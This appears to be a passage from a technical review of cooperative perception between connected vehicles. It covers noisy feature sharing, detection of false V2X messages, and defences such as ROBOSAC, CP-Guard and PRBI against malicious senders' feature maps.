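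| Method | V2XSet, clean | V2XSet, impaired | DAIR-V2X, clean | DAIR-V2X, impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 91.21 | 87.83 | 70.95 | 62.58 |
| CoAlign | 92.67 | 68.98 | 78.14 | 67.90 |
| MKD-Cooper | 91.38 | 85.73 | 77.38 | 68.29 |
| DSRC | 92.43 | 70.82 | 75.34 | 68.15 |
| V2VAM with LCRN | 94.93 | 75.62 | 70.84 | 66.71 |
| AFFormer | 96.44 | 93.34 | 78.17 | 75.13 |

A version of AFFormer that ignores other vehicles scored 81.00 on V2XSet and 67.91 on DAIR-V2X. With an impaired channel on DAIR-V2X, none of the five competing methods beat that score by half a point, while AFFormer beat it by about seven points. AFFormer's performance depends heavily on its attention across vehicles and time. When the team replaced this attention with the largest value at each cell, accuracy on V2XSet fell to 41.24, about half of what the car achieves alone.

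With the transmit power, antenna gains and receiver noise stated for the DAIR-V2X test, a roadside unit 100 metres away in free space has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 42 dB, so the noise is less than one per cent as strong as the features. Most of the damage must therefore come from G and |h|, which shrink or stretch the entire map by one factor. A receiver would normally undo this scaling. In *Semantic Communication for Cooperative Perception based on Importance Map* (2023), the receiver uses known pilot symbols from the sender to estimate the channel and correct the features before the network uses them. The correction is never perfect, and Liu and colleagues found that with only 16 pilots, unweighted fusion reached about 30 per cent even at 30 dB. But AFFormer's formula contains no correction, which probably exaggerates the harm to the competing methods.

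A separate test with fixed signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 30 dB did add heavy noise, and AFFormer led at every level. But the method averaged 113 milliseconds per sample on DAIR-V2X with a workstation graphics card, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans of a lidar that scans ten times a second.

### Would a car's radio ever deliver such features?

The main objection is that today's V2X radios cannot produce f̂. In a digital radio, noise distorts the radio wave, but because of the checksum, a feature sent as 0.5 almost always arrives as exactly 0.5 or not at all. Zhou and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that fading and noise can distort features even when the receiver decodes the packets successfully. The AFFormer simulation is described as following IEEE 802.11p, the Wi-Fi variant behind DSRC radios, but it adds noise directly to numbers that 802.11p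 would carry as bits.

Switching off the checksum would not make AFFormer's noise model realistic either. The receiver would then get flipped bits, which leave most features unchanged and change a few by a large amount, whereas AFFormer's noise shifts every feature a little.

Li, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *SoM-MTM*, accept the objection but keep the learned repair. Their sender divides a camera image into patches and puts the features of each patch, called a token, into a separate packet. They treat each packet as either perfect or lost. The sender shuffles the tokens before sending them, so that a burst of losses leaves scattered gaps instead of one large hole.

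The receiver fills each gap with a learned placeholder and passes the result through a network that attends to neighbouring patches. The network also receives a list of the packets that arrived and processes received and missing tokens with separate sets of weights. It then copies the received tokens back unchanged, so only the gaps contain guesses. When 30 to 80 per cent of packets arrived, the method reconstructed images more accurately than every alternative tested, by at least 0.34 dB. The images came from a general collection of scenes, not from cooperating cars. Like LR-V2X, this approach rebuilds missing data and does not use damaged data, so it fits the first view better than this one.

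### Sending features without bits

Feature noise would be realistic if cars used joint source-channel coding. A conventional sender compresses data (source coding) and adds error correction (channel coding) in separate steps. In the joint scheme, one neural network turns features directly into radio symbols, each a pair of numbers that sets the strength and phase of the wave. Noise shifts the symbols slightly, and a second network in the receiver turns them back into features. Both networks are trained together with a simulated channel between them. The features are not sent as bits, so no checksum rejects them, and accuracy declines gradually as reception worsens.

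In *SComCP*, Gan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared such a scheme with a digital one on OPV2V, using the same number of symbols for both. The digital scheme rounded features to 8 bits, added one redundant bit for every data bit, and sent four or eight bits per symbol. At 0 dB, SComCP came within 1.3 per cent of the accuracy of a complete map sent over a perfect channel, while the digital scheme's accuracy collapsed. *Synesthesia of Machines (SoM)-Aided LiDAR Point Cloud Transmission for Collaborative Perception* (2025) describes the same "cliff effect" for lidar data, in which conventional coding delivers error-free data in good conditions but fails sharply below a threshold.

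The comparison puts the digital radio at a disadvantage. Shannon's limit for a channel with constant strength is log₂(1 + S) bits per symbol, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At 0 dB that is one bit, but the digital scheme tried to send two or four data bits per symbol. No code could have succeeded below about 4.8 dB at the lower rate or 11.8 dB at the higher one. Real radios can switch to slower settings, but a broadcaster has to choose one setting for all its listeners. Joint coding has an advantage in broadcasting because each listener gets features as good as its own reception allows.

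Sending whole maps this way takes too much bandwidth. A map with 256 values in each of 48 by 176 cells, the size used in AFFormer's timing tests, needs about 1.1 million symbols. A 10-megahertz channel carries roughly 10 million symbols a second, so one sender transmitting ten maps a second would fill it.

*HMS-SCP* (Yeoh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sends only the most important one per cent of cells at three resolutions, with one symbol per cell, so a DAIR-V2X map takes 331 symbols. Under Rayleigh fading at 0 dB, accuracy at the 0.5 threshold stayed within 2 per cent of that achieved with a complete map sent over a perfect channel. But the 331 symbols don't include the list of which cells were sent. If the chosen cells are scattered, that list takes about 2,700 bits, and at 0 dB each bit needs at least one symbol. The list must also arrive without errors, so the scheme still needs a conventional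 digital link.

Cars would also need different radios. *Lightweight Low-SNR-Robust Semantic Communication System for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that feeding a network's real-valued outputs directly into the channel is incompatible with current digital systems. Authentication is a harder problem, because a joint decoder recovers only an approximation of what the sender transmitted, so an ordinary signature on the features would fail. The scheme would give up the main protection against outsiders to gain range in poor reception.

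### Checking only the bits that matter

A partial checksum would be a smaller change. The sender computes the checksum over only the important part of a packet, so the receiver can accept the packet even if the rest is damaged. UDP-Lite, an internet protocol from 2004, already works this way.

For 32-bit features, the checksum could cover only the sign, the exponent and the top seven fraction bits. Damage to the other 16 bits would change a normal feature by less than one per cent. But compression removes those 16 bits first, and rounding to 8 bits discards them without hurting detection.

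With 8-bit features, the checksum could cover only the upper four bits of each. Errors in the lower four would then shift a feature by at most 6 per cent of its range. At a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of 12,000-bit packets discarded would fall from 11.3 to about 5.8 per cent. This gain is modest, and it would require changing the radio itself, because the radio's own checksum covers the whole packet. The sender would also have to leave the lower bits unsigned, so an attacker could alter them freely.

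### Errors that no checksum can catch

Training on imperfect data is easier to defend when the errors arise before transmission, such as when a car misjudges its own position. Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection*, using nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. They turned its hand-checked object labels into simulated status messages, then randomly shifted and rotated the reported objects.

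Their system draws the messages onto a top-down map, with each object as a blurred shape and separate layers for class, heading, height and velocity. A learned gate sets how much of this map to add to the camera features at each location. Each object also carries a confidence value based on the typical size of the error, similar to the accuracy estimate that a satellite receiver reports. The network does not receive the actual error, so it cannot subtract it.

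The nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines detection accuracy with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. In the severe test, whole scenes and individual objects were both shifted with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and rotated with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees.

| Detector | Perfect messages | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.39 | 0.39 |
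| Camera and V2X, trained on perfect messages | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Camera and V2X, trained with small errors | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Camera and V2X, trained with large errors | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The detector trained on perfect messages relied on them so heavily that it no longer made proper use of its working cameras. Rotating the whole scene was especially harmful, since a turn of 0.3 radians moves an object 40 metres away by about 12 metres. Training with errors fixed most of this, but lowered performance by 0.10 to 0.26 points when the messages were perfect.

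Missing messages caused a similar problem. A detector trained with errors but no missing senders scored 0.69 when every vehicle able to carry a radio transmitted. When only a quarter of them did, it scored 0.34, which is worse than cameras alone. Randomly removing a quarter of the objects during training raised the 0.34 to 0.44.

The 0.90 is inflated because the simulated messages contain the labels that the test uses as correct answers. Ostendorf and colleagues also drew the errors independently, while real positioning errors can persist and affect many objects in the same way. The confidence values in the simulation were always accurate. This network would probably give more weight to a car that reports an accuracy of 10 centimetres while its position is off by three metres than to one that reports its uncertainty correctly.

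## The view that signed messages must be checked for truth

Training a network on wrong positions prepares it for ordinary errors, but a sender can also make errors that the training did not cover, or lie on purpose. A valid signature rules out neither, so the receiver has to judge whether each signed message is true before using it. In *VASP*, Ansari, Petit and colleagues (2023) call authentication the first line of defence and misbehaviour detection the second.

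*SECREDAS* (2023), on the security of cooperative driving, considers it reasonably difficult to get a valid signature on an invented message but "far from impossible" to send falsified ones. The attacker may not need to be an insider. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) showed in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* that someone with a cheap software-defined radio can imitate satellite signals and make V2X units compute false positions without detecting the attack. Honest cars then broadcast those false positions with valid signatures.

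### What one sender's messages reveal

A plausibility check tests whether a value is possible. A receiver can reject a speed that no production car reaches, or a position far outside radio range. A consistency check tests whether a message fits the sender's earlier ones.

Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second and sends ten messages per second, so its true positions are 2 metres apart. If a fault puts two successive positions 10 metres apart, the implied speed is 10 / 0.1 = 100 metres per second, or 360 kilometres per hour. The message fails the check because hardly any car can go that fast and the implied speed contradicts the 20 metres per second reported in the same message.

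Now suppose the car adds 10 metres to every position. True positions of 50 and 52 metres become 60 and 62. They are still 2 metres apart, so the implied speed is still 20 metres per second and the check passes. Any constant offset would pass, and 10 metres is enough to make a car waiting at a junction appear to be in the middle of it. The check can detect the offset only when it starts, because the reported position then jumps by 12 metres. A sender that changes its pseudonym at that moment hides the jump, because the receiver has no earlier message under the new name.

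Detecting the offset requires information from outside the sender's own messages. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the current European standard, sorts checks into five classes by what each check compares a message with. The last column shows how each class applies to the example.

| Class | Compares the message with | Constant 10-metre offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on possible values | Passes |
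| 2 | The sender's earlier messages of the same type | Passes |
| 3 | The receiver's knowledge of its surroundings, such as a map | Fails if the false position is off the road |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | Fails if the sender is in view |
| 5 | The sender's other message types, or other senders' messages | Fails if one of them contradicts it |

Class 4 is the most direct test, but it does not work for vehicles hidden behind a truck or a building, which are the ones a receiver most needs messages about. Comparison with other senders, part of class 5, could check messages about these vehicles and is the basis of a separate view.

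### Attacks made for testing

Researchers can't put cars that send false messages into real traffic, so they test detectors on simulated messages. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published *VeReMi*, the first public dataset for this purpose. It contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long, in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of vehicles send false positions once a second.

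The team tried four simple checks. One rejects positions beyond the expected radio range, and another rejects unknown senders that first appear close by. A speed check compares the claimed speed with the distance covered between two messages, and a movement check flags senders that hardly move.

| Attack | Position sent | Checks that worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position | The same point every time | Range, movement |
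| Constant offset | True position shifted by 250 metres along one axis and 150 along the other | None |
| Random position | Any point in the area | Range, speed |
| Random offset | True position shifted by up to 300 metres along each axis, redrawn every time | Speed |
| Eventual stop | True at first, then frozen | Movement (in dense traffic), speed |

Van der Heijden and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged messages that really are false, and recall, the share of false messages that the check flags. With 30 per cent attackers, the movement check had a precision of 0.3 against the constant offset in dense traffic at every threshold tested, the same as flagging messages at random. The check for sudden appearances performed worst overall, but VeReMi contains no ghost vehicles, which this check might catch.

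F2MD, a simulation framework from 2020, added speed attacks, replays, flooding and Sybil attacks. It also simulates how cars detect misbehaviour and report it to a central authority. Its developers used it to generate *VeReMi Extension*, a larger dataset with realistic sensor errors. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports 19 types of misbehaviour in the extended dataset, with 30 per cent of vehicles misbehaving in every simulation.

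VASP raised the number of attacks to 68, all on the North American BSM, and some of them target a specific safety application. For example, an emergency-brake warning appears when a BSM reports hard braking and the sender is close ahead, so the attacker invents a ghost car that meets these conditions. In a subtler version, the ghost first appears at the edge of radio range and approaches normally, building a plausible history before it brakes. VASP can also simulate senders that transmit false data only some of the time, which VeReMi and F2MD do not.

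Ansari and colleagues counted an attack as well detected if precision and recall both reached 80 per cent. Their detectors met this standard for 37 of the 68 attacks and stayed below 60 per cent for 25. These results are optimistic because they count only the best detector for each attack, and the type of attack is not known in advance. They credit F2MD's detectors with 11 attacks and VeReMi's with two, but this comparison means little. For instance, all 18 attacks on vehicle size count as poorly detected by F2MD, which does not include such attacks.

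The newest dataset, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), is smaller but better suited to training. Hermann and colleagues simulated city and motorway traffic around Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, sensor errors and pseudonym changes. They then added 15 attacks to the recorded messages, including new ones such as feigned braking and reversed heading, with 20 per cent of vehicles attacking. Earlier versions left each research group to split the data itself, which made results hard to compare. *VeReMi NextGen* has fixed training, validation and test sets, and its test data comes from a different part of the city, so a detector cannot score well by memorising streets. Hermann and colleagues report that their attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension.

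### Training a network to spot false messages

Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno (2025), in *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, trained a detector on the Extension. Its individual messages have no labels, so they compared each received message with the recorded truth. They labelled it genuine if the two matched, and otherwise gave it the name of the simulated attack.

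Next they grouped each sender's messages in fives and subtracted the values in the first from those in the other four, so that the network would not learn specific places in Luxembourg. For a car that accelerates from rest at 1 metre per second squared and sends one message per second, the position differences are 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 metres. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one message to the next, processes the differences. Its last layer outputs a probability for "genuine" and for each of eight misbehaviours, and training adjusts the network to give the correct label the highest probability.

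The subtraction also cancels a constant offset, as in the example above, so the network cannot recognise the offset once it is in place. The team did not include this attack among the eight.

Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Joins AI*, combined a smaller version of the network with hand-written rules. From the previous message's position p, speed v and acceleration a, the rules predict the next position after a time Δt as p + vΔt + ½aΔt² and the next speed as v + aΔt. Each rule then gives the new message a score from 0 (fits) to 1 (implausible):

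| Quantity | Scores 0 up to | Scores 1 from |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceleration | 8 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Speed error | 10% of predicted speed | 25% |
| Position error | 20% of expected movement | 30% |
| Distance from receiver | 200 m | 220 m |

If the scores add up to 1 or more, the rules classify the message as false. The network processes the last five messages ten times, each time with a random tenth of certain neurons switched off, and its confidence drops if the answers vary. When the rules and the network give different results, the system uses the one with the higher confidence.

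On the Extension data, the network alone flagged 1.0 per cent of genuine messages. The rules alone flagged 9.5 per cent and missed 13.6 per cent of false ones. Together they flagged 0.0 per cent of genuine messages, after rounding. They missed 6.2 per cent of false messages that replayed another car's data, and at most 0.3 per cent of those in any other attack. Replays are hard to spot because the values come from a real drive. Ghiro and colleagues blame some of the remaining errors on the simulation, where a car can turn 90 degrees in a tenth of a second and sends only one message per second.

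### A detector for incomplete data

These detectors are designed for data in which every field of every message is available. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) deleted 1 to 20 per cent of the values in the Extension data before training and testing.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Here the situation is a window of recent messages and the detector's own previous verdicts, and the action is to call the sender genuine or misbehaving. The detector receives a reward for a correct verdict and a penalty for a wrong one, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. An LSTM estimates the total future reward of each verdict, and the detector picks the verdict with the higher estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate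 towards the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate for the next step.

The comparison method, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and can handle missing values. It received the same windows of messages. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) with complete data and with 20 per cent of values deleted at random.

| Misbehaviour | Reinforcement learning, complete | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete | XGBoost, 20% missing |
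|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Sedar and Kalalas conclude that their detector consistently outperforms XGBoost, but XGBoost did better on random speed whenever values were missing. When values were missing in a pattern instead of at random, their detector lost much less accuracy and scored at least 0.80 in every case. But it was much easier to evade than XGBoost when an attacker filled the gaps with carefully chosen values.

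It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes. The detector's outputs do not change the recorded messages, so the task is close to ordinary classification, but the study did not test an LSTM trained with supervised learning. The score of 0.98 for constant offsets is also surprising, because such offsets leave the differences between messages unchanged. A network given absolute positions could learn where Luxembourg's roads are and flag cars whose reported positions fall inside buildings. That check would be useful, but it would need a map to work in another city.

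The scattered gaps resemble fields that a sender leaves empty because a sensor has failed. They don't represent packet loss either, because a failed checksum removes a whole message.

### Ignoring, reporting and revoking

The receiver's first response is to stop using the suspect message. This is harder if the car already depends on the sender, as in a platoon. In the simulations by Ghiro and colleagues, four vehicles drive at about 100 kilometres per hour, roughly 15 metres apart. When one of them detects a false message, the followers widen the gaps to about 35 metres and then switch to cruise control based on their own sensors. In the example shown, this takes about 23 seconds. The defence prevented the collisions that otherwise ended every run with constant positions, random positions or eventual stops. Some runs with replayed data still ended in collisions.

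A car that ignores a sender protects only itself, so it can also report the sender. Under the ETSI standard, the report goes to a Misbehaviour Authority and contains the suspicious messages with their signatures and certificates, plus the checks they failed. The authority can verify who sent the messages and repeat the checks. The reporting car signs the report with its short-lived certificate, encrypts it and uploads it once the car has a connection, possibly hours later at a charging station. Reporting therefore cannot prevent the immediate danger, and the standard leaves the car's own reaction to the manufacturer.

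The quality of the evidence depends on the type of check. For an impossible speed or a jump between two positions, the signed messages are proof enough. If a car reports that its camera saw an empty road where a ghost vehicle should have been, the authority has to trust the camera data, which a dishonest reporter could invent. A constant offset is again hard to prove, because the signed messages alone do not expose it.

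If the evidence is strong enough, the authority can have the sender's certificates revoked. To protect privacy, ETSI requires that the authority cannot link a vehicle's short-lived certificates to its long-term identity, so the authority needs help from the bodies that issued them. In Europe, those bodies can refuse the vehicle new authorisation tickets, but it can keep using its existing ones until they expire. The North American system puts a secret value on a revocation list, which lets receivers recognise all the vehicle's current and future certificates. The prospect of revocation may also deter attackers. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) rates one attack as hard to hide because the attacker has to sign the messages and will eventually lose the certificates.

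In North America, SAE International's J3287 covers reports about BSMs, and IEEE 1609.2.1 covers communication between vehicles and the certificate authorities. ETSI's standard also includes a format for reports about BSMs, and its *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) specifies tests of whether equipment follows that standard. But a common format does not make reporting compulsory. The European certificate policy of 2018 requires authorities to deal with misbehaviour but leaves the requirements for a reporting system to a future release. ETSI lets each manufacturer decide when a car should send a report.

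### Most alarms could be false

The datasets contain 10 to 30 per cent misbehaving vehicles so that detectors have enough examples to learn from. The share in real traffic is probably far lower. If one message in 10,000 were false, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate, which is why van der Heijden and colleagues prefer precision and recall. But precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on the share of attackers, so a figure measured on VeReMi does not apply to real traffic.

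For both situations, the next table uses the error rates that Ghiro and colleagues measured and assumes that the eight misbehaviours are equally common. The combined detector's false alarm rate rounds to 0.0 per cent, so it could be anything below 0.05 per cent.

| Detector | Correct alarms if 30% of messages are false | Correct alarms if 1 in 10,000 is false | False alarms per million messages |
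|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 80% | 0.09% | 95,000 |
| Network alone | 98% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Combined | Over 99% | 17% or more | Up to 500 |

A car that receives messages from 100 neighbours ten times a second gets a million messages in under 17 minutes. The network alone would raise ten false alarms per second, and the combined detector could still raise one every two seconds.

Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, waiting for three would cut the network's rate from one in 100 to one in a million and add a delay of 0.2 seconds. But they probably cluster, because an unusual manoeuvre or a poor satellite signal affects several messages in a row. Results from simulated platoons are more encouraging. Franceschini and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 19,200 runs and missed about 2 per cent of attacks. However, these platoons drove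 on a motorway with gently varying speed, which is easy to predict.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Wrongly ignoring one status message does no more harm than losing a packet, so a car can ignore messages on weak evidence. Revoking an honest car's certificates makes every receiver reject its messages, so the authority should first require evidence from several reporters. Sedar and Kalalas penalise missed attacks more than false alarms, which makes sense for ignoring a message but not for revoking a certificate.

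Even ignoring a message can be dangerous if it is a genuine warning wrongly flagged as false. A car that brakes hard may go from no braking to a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds, which is a jerk of about 27 metres per second cubed. Under the limits that Ghiro and colleagues use, that jerk alone is enough for the rules to classify a genuine emergency-braking message as false. The car behind would then ignore the warning unless the network overruled the rules.

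## The view that senders must be compared with one another

A car that adds 10 metres to every position it reports can pass any check that looks only at its own messages. The error is exposed when another car that can see it reports its true position. On this view, comparing overlapping reports from different vehicles is the main defence, because an attacker can make its own messages consistent but cannot control what honest vehicles nearby see and send.

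Comparison also works for feature maps, which simple plausibility rules cannot check. The receiving car can run its detector with and without a sender's map and compare the objects it finds.

Most of this research deals with attacks on feature maps. The cars all run the same network, so an insider has a copy and can calculate which small changes to its own map would cause the most errors in the receiver's detections. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, changes the map in small steps, each in the direction that increases the error fastest, and keeps every number close to its original value. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with one attacker among five senders. Average precision fell from 81.3 to 39.7 per cent, below the 63.5 per cent that the car achieved alone.

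### Sampling until the results agree

Their defence, ROBOSAC, adapts random sample consensus, a method from 1981 for fitting a model to data that contains gross errors. The receiving car proceeds as follows:

1. It detects objects using only its own sensor data.
2. It picks a random group of senders, merges their feature maps with its own and detects objects again.
3. It matches the boxes from the two results and measures how much they differ.
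4. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts the merged result. Otherwise it draws another group, and after a set number of failures it falls back on its own result.

The method assumes that an attacker's map causes many false boxes, while honest senders change the result only moderately.

Suppose that one of five senders is lying and a car is choosing two of them as partners. Six of the ten possible pairs exclude the liar, so a random pair has a 60 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that six draws all include the liar is 0.4⁶, or 0.4 per cent, so six draws give a chance of over 99 per cent of at least one clean pair. With three liars, only one pair in ten is clean, and the car needs 44 draws to pass 99 per cent. A single attacker using three pseudonyms would count as three liars.

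| Liars among five senders | Clean pairs out of ten | Draws for a 99% chance | Draws according to ROBOSAC's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 44 | 27 |
| 4 | 0 | Impossible | 113 |

The number of draws needed is N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s), where p is the desired probability of drawing at least one group without liars, η the share of liars and s the group size. The formula treats each pick as independent, as if the car could pick the same honest sender twice. This is a good approximation when there are many senders but too optimistic when there are five. If one of the five lies and the car draws groups of four, the formula gives nine draws for a 99 per cent chance. The exact chance with nine draws is 87 per cent, and Li and colleagues measured 89 per cent.

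Random draws also waste checks when there are so few senders. Trying the ten pairs without repeats takes at most ten checks, and testing the five senders one at a time takes five. Li and colleagues reject one-by-one testing because it scales poorly, but their test had only five senders.

Each check requires running the detector again, which took 27 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. The car therefore has time for about seven checks per scan at five lidar scans per second, or three at ten scans per second.

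The car also needs to know how many senders are lying. If it doesn't know, it first trusts all of them and then tries smaller groups, returning to the larger ones often enough to rule out that they failed by chance. This search took one check when no sender lied and 77, spread over several scans, when all five did.

With one attacker, three partners and up to seven draws, ROBOSAC reached 77.3 per cent, close to the 78.0 that three honest partners achieve without an attack. It needs no examples of the attack. A network trained to resist PGD scored 75.6 against that attack but only 43.2 against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might escape notice by altering the detections only slightly.

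### How CP-Guard and its successors score senders

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces random draws with a halving search that works without knowing how many senders are malicious. The car splits the senders into two groups and checks each group against its own view. It accepts every sender in a group that passes and splits a group that fails, repeating this until it has isolated the malicious senders or found enough partners.

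With one liar among 100 senders, the search takes 12 or 14 checks instead of 100. With five senders, it averages 4.8 checks for one liar and takes 8 for four, so testing senders one by one is about as good or better. The search is useful only when there are many senders, but that many senders transmitting feature maps would overload the radio channel.

CP-Guard compares maps that divide the road into cells and give each cell a probability for classes such as vehicle, pedestrian or pavement. For a single class, its agreement score is

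S = Σpq / (Σp + Σq)

where p is the probability in the car's own map, q is the probability in the merged map, and the sums run over all cells. With several classes, the formula gives rare ones more weight. Hu and colleagues call the score a loss, although a high value means agreement. They also describe a perfect match as close to 1, but the formula cannot exceed 0.5.

Suppose the car is certain of ten vehicle cells, and honest senders add six more for a car hidden behind a truck. The score is 10 / (10 + 16), or 0.38. A crude attack that adds 120 false cells lowers the score to 10 / (10 + 130), or 0.07, just below the threshold of 0.08 that worked best in the tests. But an attacker who adds a single ghost car of six cells also scores 0.38, because the score measures how much the senders changed the picture, and a real car of that size would change it by the same amount.

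The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The table shows mean intersection over union on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset. This metric is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over all classes.

| Situation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| All senders honest | 40.45% |
| Car on its own | 37.09% |
| PGD attack, no defence | 14.34% |
| PGD attack, threshold 0.02 | 25.97% |
| PGD attack, threshold 0.08 | 39.34% |
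| PGD attack, threshold 0.15 | 37.52% |

At 0.02 the car accepts attackers, and at 0.15 it rejects so many honest senders that it gains almost nothing from cooperation. The team found the best value by testing against the same attack, which a car on the road cannot do.

In *CP-uniGuard*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore have the car adjust the threshold automatically. It sets the threshold midway between a high percentile of recent scores from accepted groups and a low percentile of those from rejected groups. Their proof that this limits false alarms contains an error. For a limit of 5 per cent, they take the 95th percentile of honest scores and assume that only 5 per cent of those scores lie below it, when 95 per cent do.

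CP-uniGuard also has a score for object detection. For each object the car detected by itself, it finds the best match in the merged result and adds a penalty if the overlap is poor or the confidence has dropped. Objects that appear only in the merged result add no penalty, which makes sense because honest senders are supposed to add objects. But by this formula a ghost car adds no penalty either, even in plain view, if the attack leaves the car's own detections intact. Hu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that colluding senders could agree on a ghost in the car's blind spot, and that a car with a broken sensor may reject honest senders.

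On DAIR-V2X, CP-uniGuard raised average precision under attack from 36.55 to 58.31 per cent, against 59.43 without an attack. However, each scene has only one sender, a roadside unit. The car can ignore the unit if its messages are false, but it has no other sender to compare them with.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated detector runs. The car subtracts each received feature map from its own, and a trained classifier uses the difference to classify the sender as honest or malicious. Training pulls the classifier's internal representations of honest senders together and pushes those of attackers away. For this training, the team built a dataset of 42,200 labelled feature maps covering five kinds of attack.

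When attackers could change each number by up to 0.25, the classifier caught 97.4 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.09 per cent of honest senders. With changes of up to 0.1, it caught 82.1 per cent overall but only 57 per cent of those using a one-step relative of PGD. The detection rate for the one-step attack fell to 29 per cent when the training data did not include it. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who also optimises the changes to fool the classifier. *GCP* (2025), which presents a rival defence, objects that the method relies on knowing in advance how attackers will alter their maps.

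### When the receiving car may be compromised too

All these methods assume that the receiving car's own view is correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, because an attacker can use a laser to inject false points into the car's lidar. Its method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), compares new detections with those the car accepted in the previous frame.

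The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across both frames. On V2X-Sim, consecutive frames scored around 0.8 in normal conditions and rarely above 0.3 under attack, so the team set the threshold at 0.35.

If the similarity falls below the threshold, the car splits all vehicles, including itself, into two groups. It runs the detector on each group's feature maps and compares both results with the previous frame. If a group passes, each of its members gets one pass. This normally takes two checks per frame, however many vehicles take part. If both groups fail at the start of an attack, the car searches for a clean subset by halving.

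The passes give an estimate of the number of liars. If a coin toss assigned each vehicle to a group, the chance that a given group contained none of k liars would be about 1 in 2^k. The car reverses this relationship:

m = log₂(total checks / total passes)

Here m is the estimated number of liars. Rounds and passes are added up across vehicles, so if five vehicles have each gone through four rounds and collected five passes in total, m is log₂(20 / 5), or 2.

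After a random first round, the car puts the m most suspicious vehicles (rounding m down) in one group and the rest in the other. If m is too low, a liar remains among the rest, both groups fail and m rises. Once the suspicious group holds all the liars, the other group passes and m falls. The estimate m therefore settles near the true number of liars.

To rank the vehicles, PRBI uses Bayes' rule:

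P(honest | attack) = P(attack | honest) × P(honest) / P(attack)

The method estimates P(attack) from the share of all checks that failed, and P(attack | honest) from the share that the other vehicles failed. P(honest) combines the vehicle's probability from the previous frame, weighted 0.35, with its own pass rate, weighted 0.65. A vehicle that has never passed a check gets a probability of zero, and the car leaves out that vehicle's data. The car uses a statistical test to determine when m has stopped changing, then excludes the identified liars and stops checking.

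Yu and colleagues compared the average number of checks per frame with five vehicles:

| Share of attackers | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard's halving search | PRBI | Frames until PRBI settles | Honest vehicles PRBI wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.89 | 4.79 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0% |
| 40% | 10.36 | 6.60 | 2.35 | 2.77 | 6% |
| 60% | 8.29 | 7.59 | 2.61 | 3.36 | 0% |
| 80% | 4.73 | 8.00 | 2.86 | 4.27 | 0% |

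PRBI identified every attacker in these tests, even when attackers outnumbered honest vehicles, because it uses past data as its reference instead of a majority vote. It also caught attackers who altered their maps only in every third or fifth frame. It recovered 79.4 to 86.9 per cent of the lost precision, depending on the attack. When two of five vehicles attacked using PGD, precision at the 0.5 threshold was 17.0 per cent without a defence and 68.9 per cent with PRBI. A car working alone reached 56.4 per cent, and precision without an attack was 80.7 per cent.

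These results depend on favourable conditions. The first frame must be free of attacks, since every later judgement builds on it, and the set of attackers must stay the same. PRBI also takes much longer with larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, or about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds at V2X-Sim's five frames per second. On a busy road, many of those vehicles would have driven out of range by then.

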